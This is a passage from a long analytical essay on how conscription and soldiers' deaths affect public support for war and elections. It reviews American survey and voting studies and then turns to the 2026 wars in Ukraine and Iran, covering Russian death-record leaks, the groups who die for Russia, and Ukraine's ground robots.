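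These results do not contradict the large effect in 1972, because none of them measured opinion while the draft was still running. But they make it unlikely that a lottery number fixed many men's party for life, since a voter database is much better evidence on that question than a few hundred interviews. It seems that draft exposure can change votes while the danger lasts, but that most of the change wears off afterward.

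### Survey experiments on a new draft

The lottery divided people who were already subject to a draft. To study whether bringing one back would reduce support for a future war, researchers have used survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of a scenario, so that differences in their answers show the effect of the wording. Horowitz and Levendusky (2011), in *Drafting Support for War*, asked Americans whether a war was worth fighting and varied how the army would get its soldiers. In the passage that The National Interest's *News Flash* (2011) quotes, they report "strong support" for the view that conscription lowers public support for war, and the finding held up in several settings.

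Kriner and Shen suspected that a draft's effect on support for war would depend on a person's party and on whether the draft seemed fair. *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War* (2016) reports their first experiment, which, according to Peace Science Digest, they ran in February 2011 with a scenario in which North Korea threatened to invade South Korea and the United States considered sending troops. Telling Democrats that the government would restore the draft significantly reduced their support for the war, but less so if they also learned that a draft would make the sacrifice more equal. Republicans responded to neither piece of information. In a follow-up experiment, in which the United States was retaliating against a country that had attacked American forces, the draft still lowered support and party still mattered.

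The second finding weakens the argument that a fair draft would restrain war. The public seems to object both to the danger and to its unequal distribution, so a draft that removed the inequality would also remove one reason to oppose the war. And where Democrats already oppose a Republican president's war, a draft that changes only Democrats' views would intensify the opposition without adding many new opponents.

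An obvious weakness of these experiments is that the participants are in no danger. Real drafts also come with months of argument from politicians, and Horowitz and Levendusky accept that what leaders say could change the effect considerably (Center for a New American Security, 2012). The lottery studies are better evidence that fear of the draft influences people, since the fear was real, but they come from one unpopular war that had already lasted more than four years.

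### Do countries with a draft fight less?

Most cross-national studies do not find that countries with conscription start fewer wars, even if a draft makes their citizens more cautious. Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James reported in 2003 that countries with conscript armies got into more military disputes than countries with volunteer forces. Jeffrey Pickering's 2011 study also found no sign that conscription restrained governments. Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, considers these results alongside research on public opinion and concludes that there is little evidence that conscription makes governments less likely to start conflicts, even though several studies find that it reduces public support for them.

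Conscription could make the public more reluctant to go to war and still be associated with more war, for a few reasons. A country that expects to fight is more likely to adopt conscription, so the draft may be a sign of danger rather than a cause of it. A draft also gives a government many cheap soldiers, which may outweigh the public's reluctance. In many countries with conscription, citizens cannot remove the government, so their fear of being drafted puts little pressure on it. Margulies adds that earlier tests treated all drafts alike, although a draft that takes nearly every young man puts different people at risk than one that takes a few and excuses students.

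Theory gives no clear prediction either. Warren's *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War* models citizens who differ in what they gain from a war and how much they would mind serving. The model predicts that countries in which weak public support is enough to start a war will fight more under conscription, while countries that need strong support will fight more with volunteers. A much simpler example shows how both can be true. Suppose ten citizens each think a war is worth 3 units. A volunteer army costs each of them the same amount in tax. A draft burdens four of them by 2 units each and the other six by 5 units each, because some people dread military service more than others.

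| How the army finds soldiers | Cost to each citizen | Citizens in favour of war |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 2 for four citizens, 5 for six | 4 of 10 |
| Volunteers, low tax | 2.5 for everyone | 10 of 10 |
| Volunteers, high tax | 4 for everyone | 0 of 10 |

With a volunteer army, war starts only when the tax is low, whether it takes three supporters or six. With a draft, war always starts if three supporters are enough and never starts if six are needed. A draft therefore does most to prevent war in countries where governments already need broad consent.

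Research on casualties is also divided. Joseph Vasquez found in 2005 that democracies with conscripts lost fewer soldiers than democracies with volunteers, which suggests that leaders are more careful with the sons of ordinary voters. Horowitz, Simpson and Stam, in *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, found that volunteer armies suffered far fewer casualties than conscript armies across interstate wars in general. Vasquez's comparison of democracies bears more directly on whether voters protect conscripts. Conscript armies may also be less skilled or fight larger, more desperate wars, and either would raise their losses however careful their leaders were.

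### The draft as a check on war

Despite this record, some Americans have proposed bringing back the draft to prevent wars. The best known was Charles Rangel, a Democratic congressman from New York and a veteran of the Korean War, who introduced a bill to restore the draft in 2003. Rangel argued that the Bush administration would never have invaded Iraq if members of Congress had thought that young people from their own communities would be in danger. The House rejected the bill by 402 votes to 2 in October 2004, and Rangel voted against it too.

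Besides the practical argument for a draft, there is a fairness argument that it would make more of those who consent to a war share in the fighting. But a draft seldom reaches everyone equally. During the Vietnam War, deferments gave the families with the most influence over Congress the best chance of avoiding the danger.

Parents' ability to protect their own children is also a reason to doubt the practical argument that a draft restrains elites. The economist David Henderson, who opposes conscription, wrote for Econlib that this argument seemed plausible to him at first but very weak on a closer look. A parent's protest barely changes the chance of a war, but an effort to find a deferment or a safe posting can do a great deal for their child. The New Hampshire parents did vote in greater numbers, so seeking private protection does not entirely replace political action. But voting takes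 only an hour or two, and it is less clear that people would do much more.

The moral objection is that such a draft uses conscripts as hostages. It threatens young people, who have done nothing to cause a war, in order to influence politicians and older voters. Nobody has to fight if the threat works, but if it fails, the government sends people to war whom it conscripted partly in the hope of never having to. Kant complained that hired armies used men as instruments, and those men had at least agreed to be hired. The threat can fail, and the Center for a New American Security notes that the Vietnam War's supporters used the draft to keep that war going. Someone who thinks a draft would prevent many wars may still find it justified, but the cross-national evidence gives little reason to expect that it would.

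### Conscription law in December 2026

The United States has no draft, but men must register with the Selective Service System, the agency that would run one, when they turn 18. Only the president and Congress together could restart call-ups. In December 2025 Congress ordered the agency to register men aged 18 to 25 automatically, using other government data. ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026) reports that the change was unrelated to the Iran war and that the new system would cost about $6 million to build. It also reports that 46 states and territories already registered men automatically in some form, for instance when they got a driving licence. The change's sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, presented it as a way to save money and help men obey the law. *Automatic Draft Registration* (2026), from the Quaker lobby Friends Committee on National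 Legislation, calls on Congress to repeal the system instead of automating it.

The law on automatic draft registration takes effect on 19 December 2026, and the Selective Service System does not look ready. *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration* (Hasbrouck, 2026) reports that the agency sent proposed rules to the White House on 30 March and withdrew them on 23 July. Hasbrouck, who went to prison in 1983 for organising resistance to registration, believes that the White House did not want to draw attention to a draft during an unpopular war. This is a guess, since neither the White House nor the agency explained the decision. Other preparations continued. On the day of the withdrawal, *Selective Service System seeks software to aid the military draft* (Wilkers, 2026) reported that the agency was looking for better tools to work out the staff and resources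 it would need.

In mid-October the Selective Service System was still telling men on its website to register themselves. By 27 November it had published no details of the new programme, according to *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft* (2026), a leaflet from COMD, an anti-draft group in San Diego. New registration forms require two rounds of public comment, one of 60 days and one of 30. If the agency needs new forms and has not begun, it cannot finish by the 19 December deadline and must either miss it or ask Congress for more time. Full automatic registration would not bring back the draft, but it would make one easier to run. COMD says that a draft has been practically impossible because millions of men have never registered.

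European governments have gone further, mainly because of Russia. Lithuania restored conscription in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2023. Croatia's parliament voted in October 2025 to restore two months of compulsory training. Denmark, which drafts by lottery when it has too few volunteers, extended the lottery to women who turned 18 after 1 July 2025. Germany suspended conscription in 2011. A law passed in December 2025 requires young German men to complete a questionnaire about their willingness and fitness to serve, but service remains voluntary unless parliament votes to make it compulsory. France chose a ten-month voluntary scheme. These armies exist mainly to defend their own territory and their neighbours', so American research on support for distant wars may not apply well to them. An invaded country has little choice about whether to fight, though its citizens can still object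 to how long the fighting lasts.

### Draft exposure when machines do more of the fighting

Automated fighting could reduce the number of people an army drafts, and those it drafts may be in less danger. Suppose a country drafts 10% of its young men, and 2% of those die. A young man's risk of dying because of the draft is then 1 in 500. If machines halve the number of men drafted and cut their death rate to 0.2%, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000.

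The political effect of a draft might fall even faster than the risk to draftees. In New Hampshire, a son's low draft number clearly affected his parents' voting only in towns where the war had already killed someone. If an army drafted people but lost few of them, most towns would have no deaths, and in such towns the effect was small and uncertain. A call-up would still interrupt work and study, but Erikson and Stoker thought men had reconsidered their politics because they feared something worse than losing a year.

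A draft can also become less equal when the military needs fewer people, as happened with deferments during the Korean and Vietnam wars. A lottery without exemptions would avoid this, and everyone would face the risk of being drafted until they learned their numbers. Kriner and Shen's experiment suggests that such a draft would also provoke less opposition to war among Democrats than an unequal one.

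Automation does not guarantee that armies will need fewer people. Ukraine and Russia still mobilise men despite their drones, and only autonomous weapons seem likely to reduce the number of operators by much. Automation seems more certain to change which people armies want. Hasbrouck reports that the Selective Service's exercises in January 2026 gave priority to drafting people with special skills, such as robotics operators, cyber security specialists, welders and electricians, and that such a draft might take men and women up to the age of 45. Congress would have to change the law before the agency could draft women. Under this plan, a 44-year-old welder could be more likely to be drafted than a healthy 20-year-old student, and the young men whose fear of the draft shaped the politics of 1972 would no longer be the main people at risk.

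## How soldiers' deaths affect opinion and elections

Without a draft, most voters know of a war's deaths mainly through the news. The best-known account of how those deaths change opinion is the political scientist John Mueller's 1973 book *War, Presidents and Public Opinion*. Mueller wanted to explain why support for the Korean War collapsed within months and then declined slowly, while support for the Vietnam War declined fairly steadily. Lorell and Kelley (1985), in *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War*, describe how Mueller compared the two wars' tactics, origins, economic effects and opponents at home. He found that the total number of American casualties, which rose faster in Korea, fitted both declines best.

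### Mueller's logarithmic model

Mueller measured support by the share of Americans who told pollsters that entering the war had not been a mistake. The public seemed sensitive to small losses early in a war but only to large losses later, so Mueller related support to the logarithm of the casualty total. The logarithm of 100 is 2, that of 1,000 is 3, and so on:

support = a − b × log₁₀(casualties so far)

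Here *a* reflects how popular the war was at the start, and *b* is the number of percentage points lost each time the total grows tenfold. Mueller estimated *b* at about 15 in both wars. *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"*, by the blogger Miller (2007), quotes Mueller's explanation that a rise from 100 to 1,000 counts the same as one from 10,000 to 100,000.

Suppose that *a* is 95 for some imaginary war.

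| Deaths so far | Logarithm | Predicted support | Extra deaths since the row above | Points of support lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 80% | – | – |
| 100 | 2 | 65% | 90 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 50% | 900 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 35% | 9,000 | 15 |

Support falls as much when deaths rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 1,000 to 10,000, though the second increase is ten times as large. Mueller's totals included the wounded and missing, but the table counts only deaths. If the number of wounded stays in proportion to the number of dead, this difference changes *a* but not *b*.

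In this example, a technology that kept deaths at 30 instead of 3,000 would leave support at 73% instead of 43%. But early deaths would still reduce support much more than later ones, since the eleventh death lowers it by 0.6 points and the 10,001st by less than a thousandth of a point.

Nobody can be confident that the curve holds for so few deaths. In 2005 Mueller counted only three wars since 1945 (Korea, Vietnam and Iraq) in which American troops had fought sustained ground combat and lost more than 300 people in action. Sidman and Norpoth (2012), in *Fighting to win*, refitted Mueller's formula to deaths in action and estimated percentage support as 132.2 − 20.5 × log₁₀(deaths) for Korea and 82.3 − 9.6 × log₁₀(deaths) for Vietnam. For a war with 20 deaths, the Vietnam formula gives 70% support and the Korean formula gives over 105%, which is impossible.

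Lorell and Kelley wrote their report for the US Air Force, as part of research into unmanned systems meant to minimize American casualties. They argued that sparing soldiers would let the public debate an intervention on its merits and give presidents more politically defensible options. Their interviews with 13 former officials also suggest that casualties are slow to restrain governments. Concern about casualties and public support had little or no influence on the pace of the 1965 build-up in Vietnam, although George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that support would fall as it had during the Korean War. By 1968 falling support had become a decisive influence on President Johnson's policy.

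### Doubts about the curve

A running total of deaths can only rise, so it will correlate with anything else that worsens as a war goes on. Sidman and Norpoth tried to correct for this by using related poll questions to fill some of the months without data, choosing a statistical method that handles the remaining gaps, and accounting for how opinion in one month carries over into the next. They also accounted for two shocks: China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950, which lowered support by about 22 points, and the communists' surprise Tet Offensive in Vietnam in January 1968, which eventually lowered it by about 14.

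With these corrections, the effect of deaths in Korea disappeared, and in Vietnam it shrank from 9.6 points per tenfold rise to 3.6. The Korean estimate has a margin of error wide enough to include Mueller's 15 points. The Vietnam estimate is precise enough to rule that out, though many Americans also died in Tet, so treating it as a separate shock may hide some of the effect of deaths. Support for the Vietnam War was the same in November 1967 as in November 1964, despite three years of mounting losses, which is hard to reconcile with a steep drop in support as deaths rise.

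Other wars fit the formula poorly too. In early 1944, after far more American deaths than in either later war, only 14% of Americans thought they would come to see entering the Second World War as a mistake. Support for the Iraq war fell much faster than the pattern in earlier wars suggested. A majority first called the invasion a mistake in June 2004, after about 800 American deaths. In Vietnam, that happened in August 1968, after tens of thousands of deaths. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iraq war support fell so fast* reports Mueller's explanation that Americans were less committed to the cause in Iraq, especially once many had discounted the main reasons for invading. The number of deaths a public will accept therefore depends heavily on what it thinks the war is for.

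### Recent deaths and deaths nearby

In *War Casualties and Public Opinion* (1998), the political scientists Scott Gartner and Gary Segura reanalysed Mueller's data and found that recent deaths help to explain opinion when losses are accelerating. Suppose one war kills 100 soldiers a month for ten months, and another kills 10 a month for nine months and then 910 in the tenth. Mueller's formula gives both wars the same drop in support by the end, because each has killed 1,000 soldiers. Gartner and Segura would expect the second to lose support much more sharply in its last month.

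Deaths also seem to affect opinion more near the soldiers' homes. In a later chapter, Gartner and Segura (2021) broke down deaths in Korea and Vietnam by date and home town, and found that these figures explained opinion better than the logged national total. This local effect limits how many people a small war can influence. Even in the Iraq War, more than half of US counties had lost nobody by November 2006, while Hollidaysburg, a Pennsylvania town of 6,000, had held four military funerals (Daniloff 2008, *All's Not Fair in War*).

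People who live far from any funeral depend on news coverage to learn of soldiers' deaths. Althaus et al. (2014) compared five wars and found that the tendency to minimise war's human costs had changed little in a century. The clearest evidence that coverage matters comes from the countries that sent troops to Afghanistan. *Losing on the Home Front* reports that soldiers' deaths increased both news coverage and public demand for withdrawal. When a major sporting match coincided with the deaths, coverage fell and the effect on opinion was significantly weaker. Sports schedules are unrelated to how a war is going, so the difference is good evidence that deaths affect opinion partly through news coverage.

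### Whether people expect to win

Some researchers think the public will tolerate many deaths in a war it expects to win. In *Success Matters*, Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler (2005/06) tracked President George W. Bush's approval rating and total American deaths in Iraq, and asked Americans how many deaths they would accept. Approval rose during the invasion despite the deaths. It fell as deaths mounted during the occupation, then stayed at about 50% after the United States handed sovereignty to an Iraqi government, although Americans kept dying at the same rate. They concluded that tolerance depends on whether people think a war is right and, more strongly, on whether they expect it to succeed.

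In a 2006 exchange with Reifler and Gelpi, *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*, Louis Klarevas objected that most Americans still expected success in Iraq that June, yet about 60% disapproved of how Bush was handling the war. Gelpi and Reifler answered that their claim was about change over time. Between October 2004 and June 2006, disapproval rose by about 10 points and expectations of success fell by about 10. But deaths also rose to two and a half times their earlier level. Under Mueller's slope, support falls 15 points for each tenfold rise in deaths, so that increase would imply a loss of 6 points (15 × log₁₀ 2.5). These figures therefore fit both explanations, falling expectations of success and rising deaths.

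Supporting a war may also lead people to say it is going well. Sidman and Norpoth found that in February 1968, seven in ten Americans who saw progress in Vietnam supported the war, compared with two in ten of those who thought the United States was losing ground. Some of that gap could come from supporters defending their opinion.

Klarevas also pointed to an earlier survey by Feaver and Gelpi, which asked how many American deaths would be acceptable in an invasion of Iraq to stop it from getting weapons of mass destruction. The average answer was about 30,000, but a few very high answers pulled it up. The median was 500 and the most common answer was 100. All three figures are well above the American death toll in the Iran war.

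### What party leaders say

Adam Berinsky doubts that ordinary people judge a war by its death toll. His 2007 article *Assuming the Costs of War* used data from the Second World War and the Iraq war. According to Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*, it challenges the belief that battlefield successes and failures determine support. Americans' estimates of the number of deaths in Iraq varied wildly, and their accuracy had almost nothing to do with what people thought of the war. On this account, most people take their view from party leaders they trust. Support stays high while leaders of both parties agree, but splits along party lines when they disagree, especially among people who follow politics closely.

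The Korean War is a difficult case for this account. In 1951 President Truman, a Democrat, dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to widen the war and win it. Sidman and Norpoth found that Democrats sided with MacArthur over Truman by about five to four, and that people who followed foreign affairs closely were no more divided by party than others. But party loyalty may be stronger now. Andrew Payne of the think tank Chatham House told the Miami Herald in 2026 that presidents are increasingly able to rally only their own party's voters.

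### Evidence that would separate the explanations

In most wars, deaths mount, hopes of victory fade and politicians begin to disagree at about the same time, so national polls alone cannot show which of these turned the public against the war. These three explanations differ most in what they predict for a long, indecisive war in which few of a country's own soldiers die.

| Explanation | What lowers support | Likely opinion of a long war with few deaths |
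|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | Each tenfold rise in the total | Falls early, then hardly changes |
| Recent and local deaths | Losses that are accelerating or close to home | Falls after a deadly attack, mostly in the places that lost people |
| Expected success | Signs that the war cannot be won | Keeps falling |
| Party leaders | Criticism from leaders whom voters trust | Depends on whether the leaders agree |

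A survey experiment could vary each cause separately by describing the same war with 20 or 2,000 deaths, with victory likely or unlikely, and with the opposition party for or against it. Researchers could then measure how much each change affects support for the war, though not how people react to months of real news. Comparing neighbouring towns would help isolate the effect of local deaths, because the towns hear the same national leaders and the same news from the front. If support falls further in the town that has lost someone, neither party leaders nor the prospect of victory can easily explain the difference.

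### Deaths and votes

Kriner and Shen's 2007 study, reviewed in Musgrave's *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share*, compared local military death rates with the change in the Republican share of the vote in the 2006 Senate elections. It allowed for the quality of the opponent, campaign spending, Bush's 2004 vote, unemployment, and the shares of soldiers and veterans in the population. The Republican share fell more in states and counties with higher death rates, and the effect was greater for sitting senators.

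Kriner and Shen took this as proof that a war with fairly modest losses can change elections. But more than 2,500 Americans had died in Iraq by then, over a hundred times as many as in the Iran war. The county results also depend on a minority of counties. Daniloff reports that 13% of counties had lost more than three people per 100,000, and a county of 30,000 would pass that rate with a single death.

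Ten years later, the places that had turned against Republicans over Iraq seemed to return to them. *Battlefield Casualties and Ballot-Box Defeat* (Kriner and Shen, 2020) found that states and counties with higher military death rates gave more support to Donald Trump in 2016, and linked this to his promise to avoid "stupid wars". The Real News, in an interview with Shen, reported the pair's suggestion that Hillary Clinton may have lost Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Michigan because of the backlash.

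This claim is weaker than the one about 2006. Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, so almost any small influence could have decided them. Places with many casualties tend to have lower incomes and less schooling, and voters without degrees moved towards Trump across the country. In These Times' *A New Study Shows Hillary Clinton's Hawkishness May Have Cost Her the Election* notes that members of the military favoured Trump by two to one, so places that send many soldiers may have supported him for reasons other than casualties. Poverty alone would not explain why the same places had turned away from the Republicans in the mid-2000s, which supports Kriner and Shen's claim. But their study compares places, so it cannot show that people who knew the dead changed their votes.

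Voters do not always punish a government for deaths. Bush won re-election in 2004 during the Iraq war, and Franklin Roosevelt won in 1944 during the Second World War. Sidman and Norpoth cite a multi-country study by Michael Koch in which casualties raised governing parties' vote share, especially in shorter conflicts. They also cite British research in which Iraqi civilian deaths reduced support for Tony Blair, so voters do not respond only to their own country's losses.

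### Telling people who dies

If deaths move opinion mainly where people see them, telling the whole country about the casualty gap might spread the effect. Palaima (2011) describes an experiment in which Kriner and Shen tested this on more than a thousand Americans in 2007. Everyone learned how many Americans had died in Iraq, then read about a future president sending troops to stop Iran's nuclear programme and keep Iranian-backed forces out of Iraq. One group was also told that poor communities had suffered higher death rates than rich ones, and another that all communities had suffered equally. People told of the gap would accept 40% fewer deaths than those given neither message, while people told that the losses were equal would accept more. *Reassessing American Casualty Sensitivity*, which reports two experiments of this kind, concludes that Americans care about who dies as well as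 how many.

Like the draft experiments, this one used an imaginary war. A critic in *The Nation* called Kriner and Shen's faith in open discussion "profoundly naïve" because inequality in war was already widely known. Millions of Americans had seen Michael Moore's 2004 film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which made the same complaint, yet President Obama still sent 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan.

Kriner and Shen agree with the critic's main objection, that the communities with the most deaths have the least influence in Washington, and they found that war deaths reduce that influence further. People in high-casualty communities lose confidence in government and take less part in politics, so politicians can more easily ignore the places with the most reason to object. The New Hampshire parents of the Vietnam years took more part in politics, but they had sons to protect from the draft. When a volunteer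 dies, the neighbours feel grief and anger, but their own children face no draft.

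## Who is killed when machines do more of the fighting

Machines can reduce the political pressure created by soldiers' deaths only if they prevent those deaths, and the evidence from the wars of 2026 conflicts on whether they do. In Ukraine, both armies use far more drones than were used in any earlier war, and more soldiers have died than in any other European war since 1945. In the war on Iran, the United States controlled the air, did not invade, and lost about 20 people.

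### Military deaths in Russia and Ukraine

Russia last gave an official death toll in September 2022, when its defence minister said just under 6,000 soldiers had died. On 1 November 2026 two hacker groups, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, announced they had broken into Rosstat, the Russian statistics agency. They gave journalists nearly every death record in Russia from 2021 to 29 September 2026, without names. Reporters at Mediazona, an independent Russian outlet, checked the records against inheritance files, court rulings and their own list of named dead, and concluded that the records were genuine (*Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead*, 2026).

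Meduza's *A leak from Russia's federal statistics agency* (2026) compares the totals that Russian outlets, including iStories and Novaya Gazeta Europe, drew from the leak. Mediazona, the BBC's Russian service and volunteers compile the older, separate named list from obituaries, relatives' posts and local news. Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026) gives the list's latest count.

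| Source | Russian military deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Named list, 7 December 2026 | 292,000 | Deaths that journalists and volunteers verified one by one |
| Death records, Meduza and Mediazona | 490,000 | Deaths registered by late September 2026 |
| iStories | 611,000 | Registered deaths plus an estimate of late registrations |
| Novaya Gazeta Europe | 670,000 | The same, with a different model |
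| Meduza and Mediazona | More than 700,000 | The same, with missing soldiers presumed dead |

The 490,000 figure is close to a minimum, because it relies on individual records and because other outlets reached between 474,000 and 499,000 from the same data. The higher totals depend on how many missing soldiers are dead and how slowly registry offices record them. The iStories total is probably too low, because it leaves out people declared dead by a court, who already account for more than 40,000 registered deaths. The records show more than 19,000 deaths in the worst month, May 2025, or over 600 a day (Shukiurov 2026, *Rosstat leaks*). Russian troops were then attacking towards Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine.

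Ukraine's losses are less certain. In February 2026 President Zelensky said that 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died and that many more were missing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 100,000 and 140,000 Ukrainians and 325,000 Russians had died by December 2025. The Russian estimate now looks too low, because Russia would have had to lose about 42,000 soldiers a month, more than twice the number recorded in May 2025, to reach 700,000 by the following September. The Ukrainian estimate could be wrong too. Ukraine has less than a third of Russia's population, so the gap between the two countries' losses is smaller relative to population.

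Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes figures for its military deaths by weapon. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament who works on defence, told *The New York Times* in March 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. This is one official's estimate, and it includes the wounded, so the drones' share of deaths could be different. It could be lower, because a small drone carries less explosive than an artillery shell, or higher, because a pilot can send a second drone after a wounded soldier.

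Whatever share of the losses drones have caused, they did not necessarily make the war deadlier than it would have been without them. Artillery caused most of the losses in the first year, and Russian commanders have repeatedly sent infantry into attacks in which many soldiers died. But drones clearly have not kept the soldiers of either army out of danger.

### Why infantry still hold ground

A drone can stop an attack, but it cannot occupy a trench. A small attack drone flies for well under an hour, flies badly in fog, rain and wind, and may lose its radio link to jamming. It cannot search a cellar or guard prisoners, and its pilot may miss a few men creeping past at night. The enemy can walk into any position left empty, so both armies keep small groups of infantry forward, hidden and far apart.

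In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines without any soldiers, but Russian drones defeated the attack. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) expects the setback to matter little, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and the next group might get through. At least one earlier attack succeeded. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots in an assault without Ukrainian infantry. Holding a captured position is probably harder for machines than taking it, since someone has to recharge and repair them within range of the enemy.

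### Supply runs, evacuation and ground robots

Infantry who stay forward need food, ammunition and a way out if they are hurt. *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026) describes how drones made these needs harder to meet. Units scatter and dig in to avoid drones, so they need more batteries, jamming equipment and building materials, and each delivery is more dangerous. A driver several kilometres behind the front used to be out of the enemy's sight for most of the trip. Now a drone pilot can watch the road, choose a vehicle and follow it.

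Evacuation has the same problem, but worse. Carrying a stretcher usually takes four people, who move slowly and cannot easily hide, so rescuing one soldier exposes four others. An ambulance is faster but easier to see. Medics often wait for darkness or bad weather, and a soldier who could have survived with surgery within an hour may die after waiting a day.

Ground robots take over some of these trips. Most are small, unarmed vehicles that a person steers from a distance. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian military's DELTA system recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. The year's total had passed 203,000 by early December, according to the defence ministry figure in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Farr estimates that supply and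 evacuation make up about 19 of every 20 tasks in the units that use the most robots, so few are combat.

If each August mission would otherwise have taken two soldiers, robots spared Ukrainian troops about 50,000 trips exposed to drone attack that month. The true number is lower, because commanders would not have sent soldiers on some of those missions. The figures also don't measure how many lives the robots saved. A robot carrying a casualty has no medic aboard, and a drone can hit it as easily as it can hit a truck.

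The protection also lasts only as long as the robots do. Ukrainian forces say they hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses pushed Russia back to using troops and armoured vehicles for supply (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful because the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally since 2022 is only 3,213. Still, an army with few robots left has to send drivers again, on roads more dangerous than before.

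### Who dies for Russia

Russia has mostly kept the young men it drafts for ordinary military service out of combat, as the Kremlin's official policy promises. Meduza's *Mediazona names at least 350 Russian conscripts killed in Ukraine* (2026) shows that it has broken this promise, but 350 is a tiny part of a list of the dead that held about 285,000 names at the time. In September 2022 the government called up 300,000 reservists, and hundreds of thousands of men left the country. It has not announced another call-up since, and has instead recruited prisoners and men who would fight for money.

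*Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (Basmat, 2026) breaks down the dead whose names journalists had confirmed by 27 August. More than 88,600 were volunteers (36%), 26,600 were prisoners (11%) and 20,000 were mobilised reservists (8%). Most of the others were regular soldiers or men whose route into the army is unclear. Airborne troops suffered the heaviest losses in the first weeks of the war. In late 2022 the Wagner mercenary company recruited prisoners for assaults around the city of Bakhmut, and by March 2023 prisoners were the largest group among the dead. Volunteers had overtaken them by September 2024.

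Money is the main reason men volunteer. In July 2024 President Putin raised the federal payment for signing a contract from 195,000 roubles to 400,000, more than four months' average pay. The regions add their own payments, and Moscow offered 1.9 million that summer. The economist Vladislav Inozemtsev calculated that the family of a 35-year-old who served for a year and then died would receive about 14.5 million roubles, which in some regions was more than he could have earned by 60. The same sum attracts far more men where wages are low and jobs are scarce. Kriner and Shen call this selection, and it is much stronger in Russia than in the United States.

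Russia's war dead are spread very unevenly across the country. In February 2026, when the list of verified deaths had just passed 200,000 names, about 9,300 came from Bashkortostan, a republic of some 4 million people in the Urals, and just under 3,200 from Moscow, a city of more than 13 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Verified Russian Deaths in Ukraine War Exceed 200K, Independent Tally Shows* (2026). That is roughly 230 deaths per 100,000 residents in Bashkortostan and 25 in Moscow, a ratio of nine to one. The gap between America's poorest and richest communities in the Iraq war was far smaller, but that comparison was between broad groups of places, not between a hard-hit region and the capital.

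The list may exaggerate the contrast, because villages usually announce deaths and Moscow neighbourhoods may not. Death records avoid this problem and also show heavy losses in the east. Bloomberg analysed them and attributed to the war about a third of deaths among men aged 18 to 49 in Buryatia, Tuva and Zabaykalsky, three poor regions of Siberia, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, *У трьох регіонах росії кожен третій померлий чоловік віком до 50 років* (2026). Income does not fully explain the differences between regions, since Tatarstan, an oil-producing republic that is better off than most, had about 7,500 named dead from a population similar to Bashkortostan's.

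A 2023 study by the sociologist Alexey Bessudnov in *Demographic Research* compared death rates by region and ethnicity, using the names of more than 20,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine. Rates were highest in poorer parts of Siberia and the Far East and lowest in Moscow and St Petersburg. Buryats and Tuvans, two Asian peoples of southern Siberia, died out of proportion to their numbers. Bessudnov thought regional poverty accounted for much of the ethnic difference, since these peoples live mostly in places where the army is among the best-paying employers. The study covers only about the first 14 months of the war, before the largest bonuses. Higher bonuses probably strengthened the link between poverty and deaths, though they may also have attracted men from places that had sent few soldiers before.

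Foreigners also die fighting for Russia. Shukiurov counts 6,947 foreign dead in the leaked records, of whom 58.9%, about 4,100, were citizens of five Central Asian countries. Like the contractors who worked for the US military, they had no vote in the country that sent them to fight.

### Who Ukraine mobilises

Ukraine cannot rely on volunteers alone, because it is defending its own territory against a larger army. It conscripts men from the age of 25 (27 before April 2024), and commanders put the average age of its soldiers at over 40. The draft therefore falls mostly on middle-aged workers, many with children, rather than on students like those who feared the American draft lottery.

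Ukraine does not publish its dead by region or income, so evidence about class comes mostly from the conscription rules and how officials apply them. Employers in critical industries can exempt some staff, and since December 2024 an exempt worker has generally had to earn at least 20,000 hryvnias a month. This favours people with formal, better-paid jobs over farm labourers and people who work for cash. Bribery favours those with savings, and in August 2023 Zelensky dismissed the heads of every regional recruitment office after investigators found officials selling exemptions. The burden probably falls more heavily on poorer and rural men, but nobody has measured the gap as Kriner and Shen did for the United States.

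### American deaths and injuries in the Iran war

None of the first 14 Americans to die in the Iran war was an infantry soldier. The table draws on KTVU's *Remembering the 13 service members who died in Iran conflict* (2026) and, for the July death, AP's *US military death toll in Iran war rises to 14* (2026).

| Date and place | What happened | Deaths | Jobs of the dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, Kuwait | Iranian drone hit a command centre at Port Shuaiba | 6 | Supply, vehicle repair, computing, data, communications, military police |
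| 1 March, Saudi Arabia | Attack on an air base | 1 | Supply |
| 12 March, Iraq | Refuelling plane crashed | 6 | Aircrew |
| 1 July, Arabian Sea | Navy helicopter crashed | 1 | Pilot |

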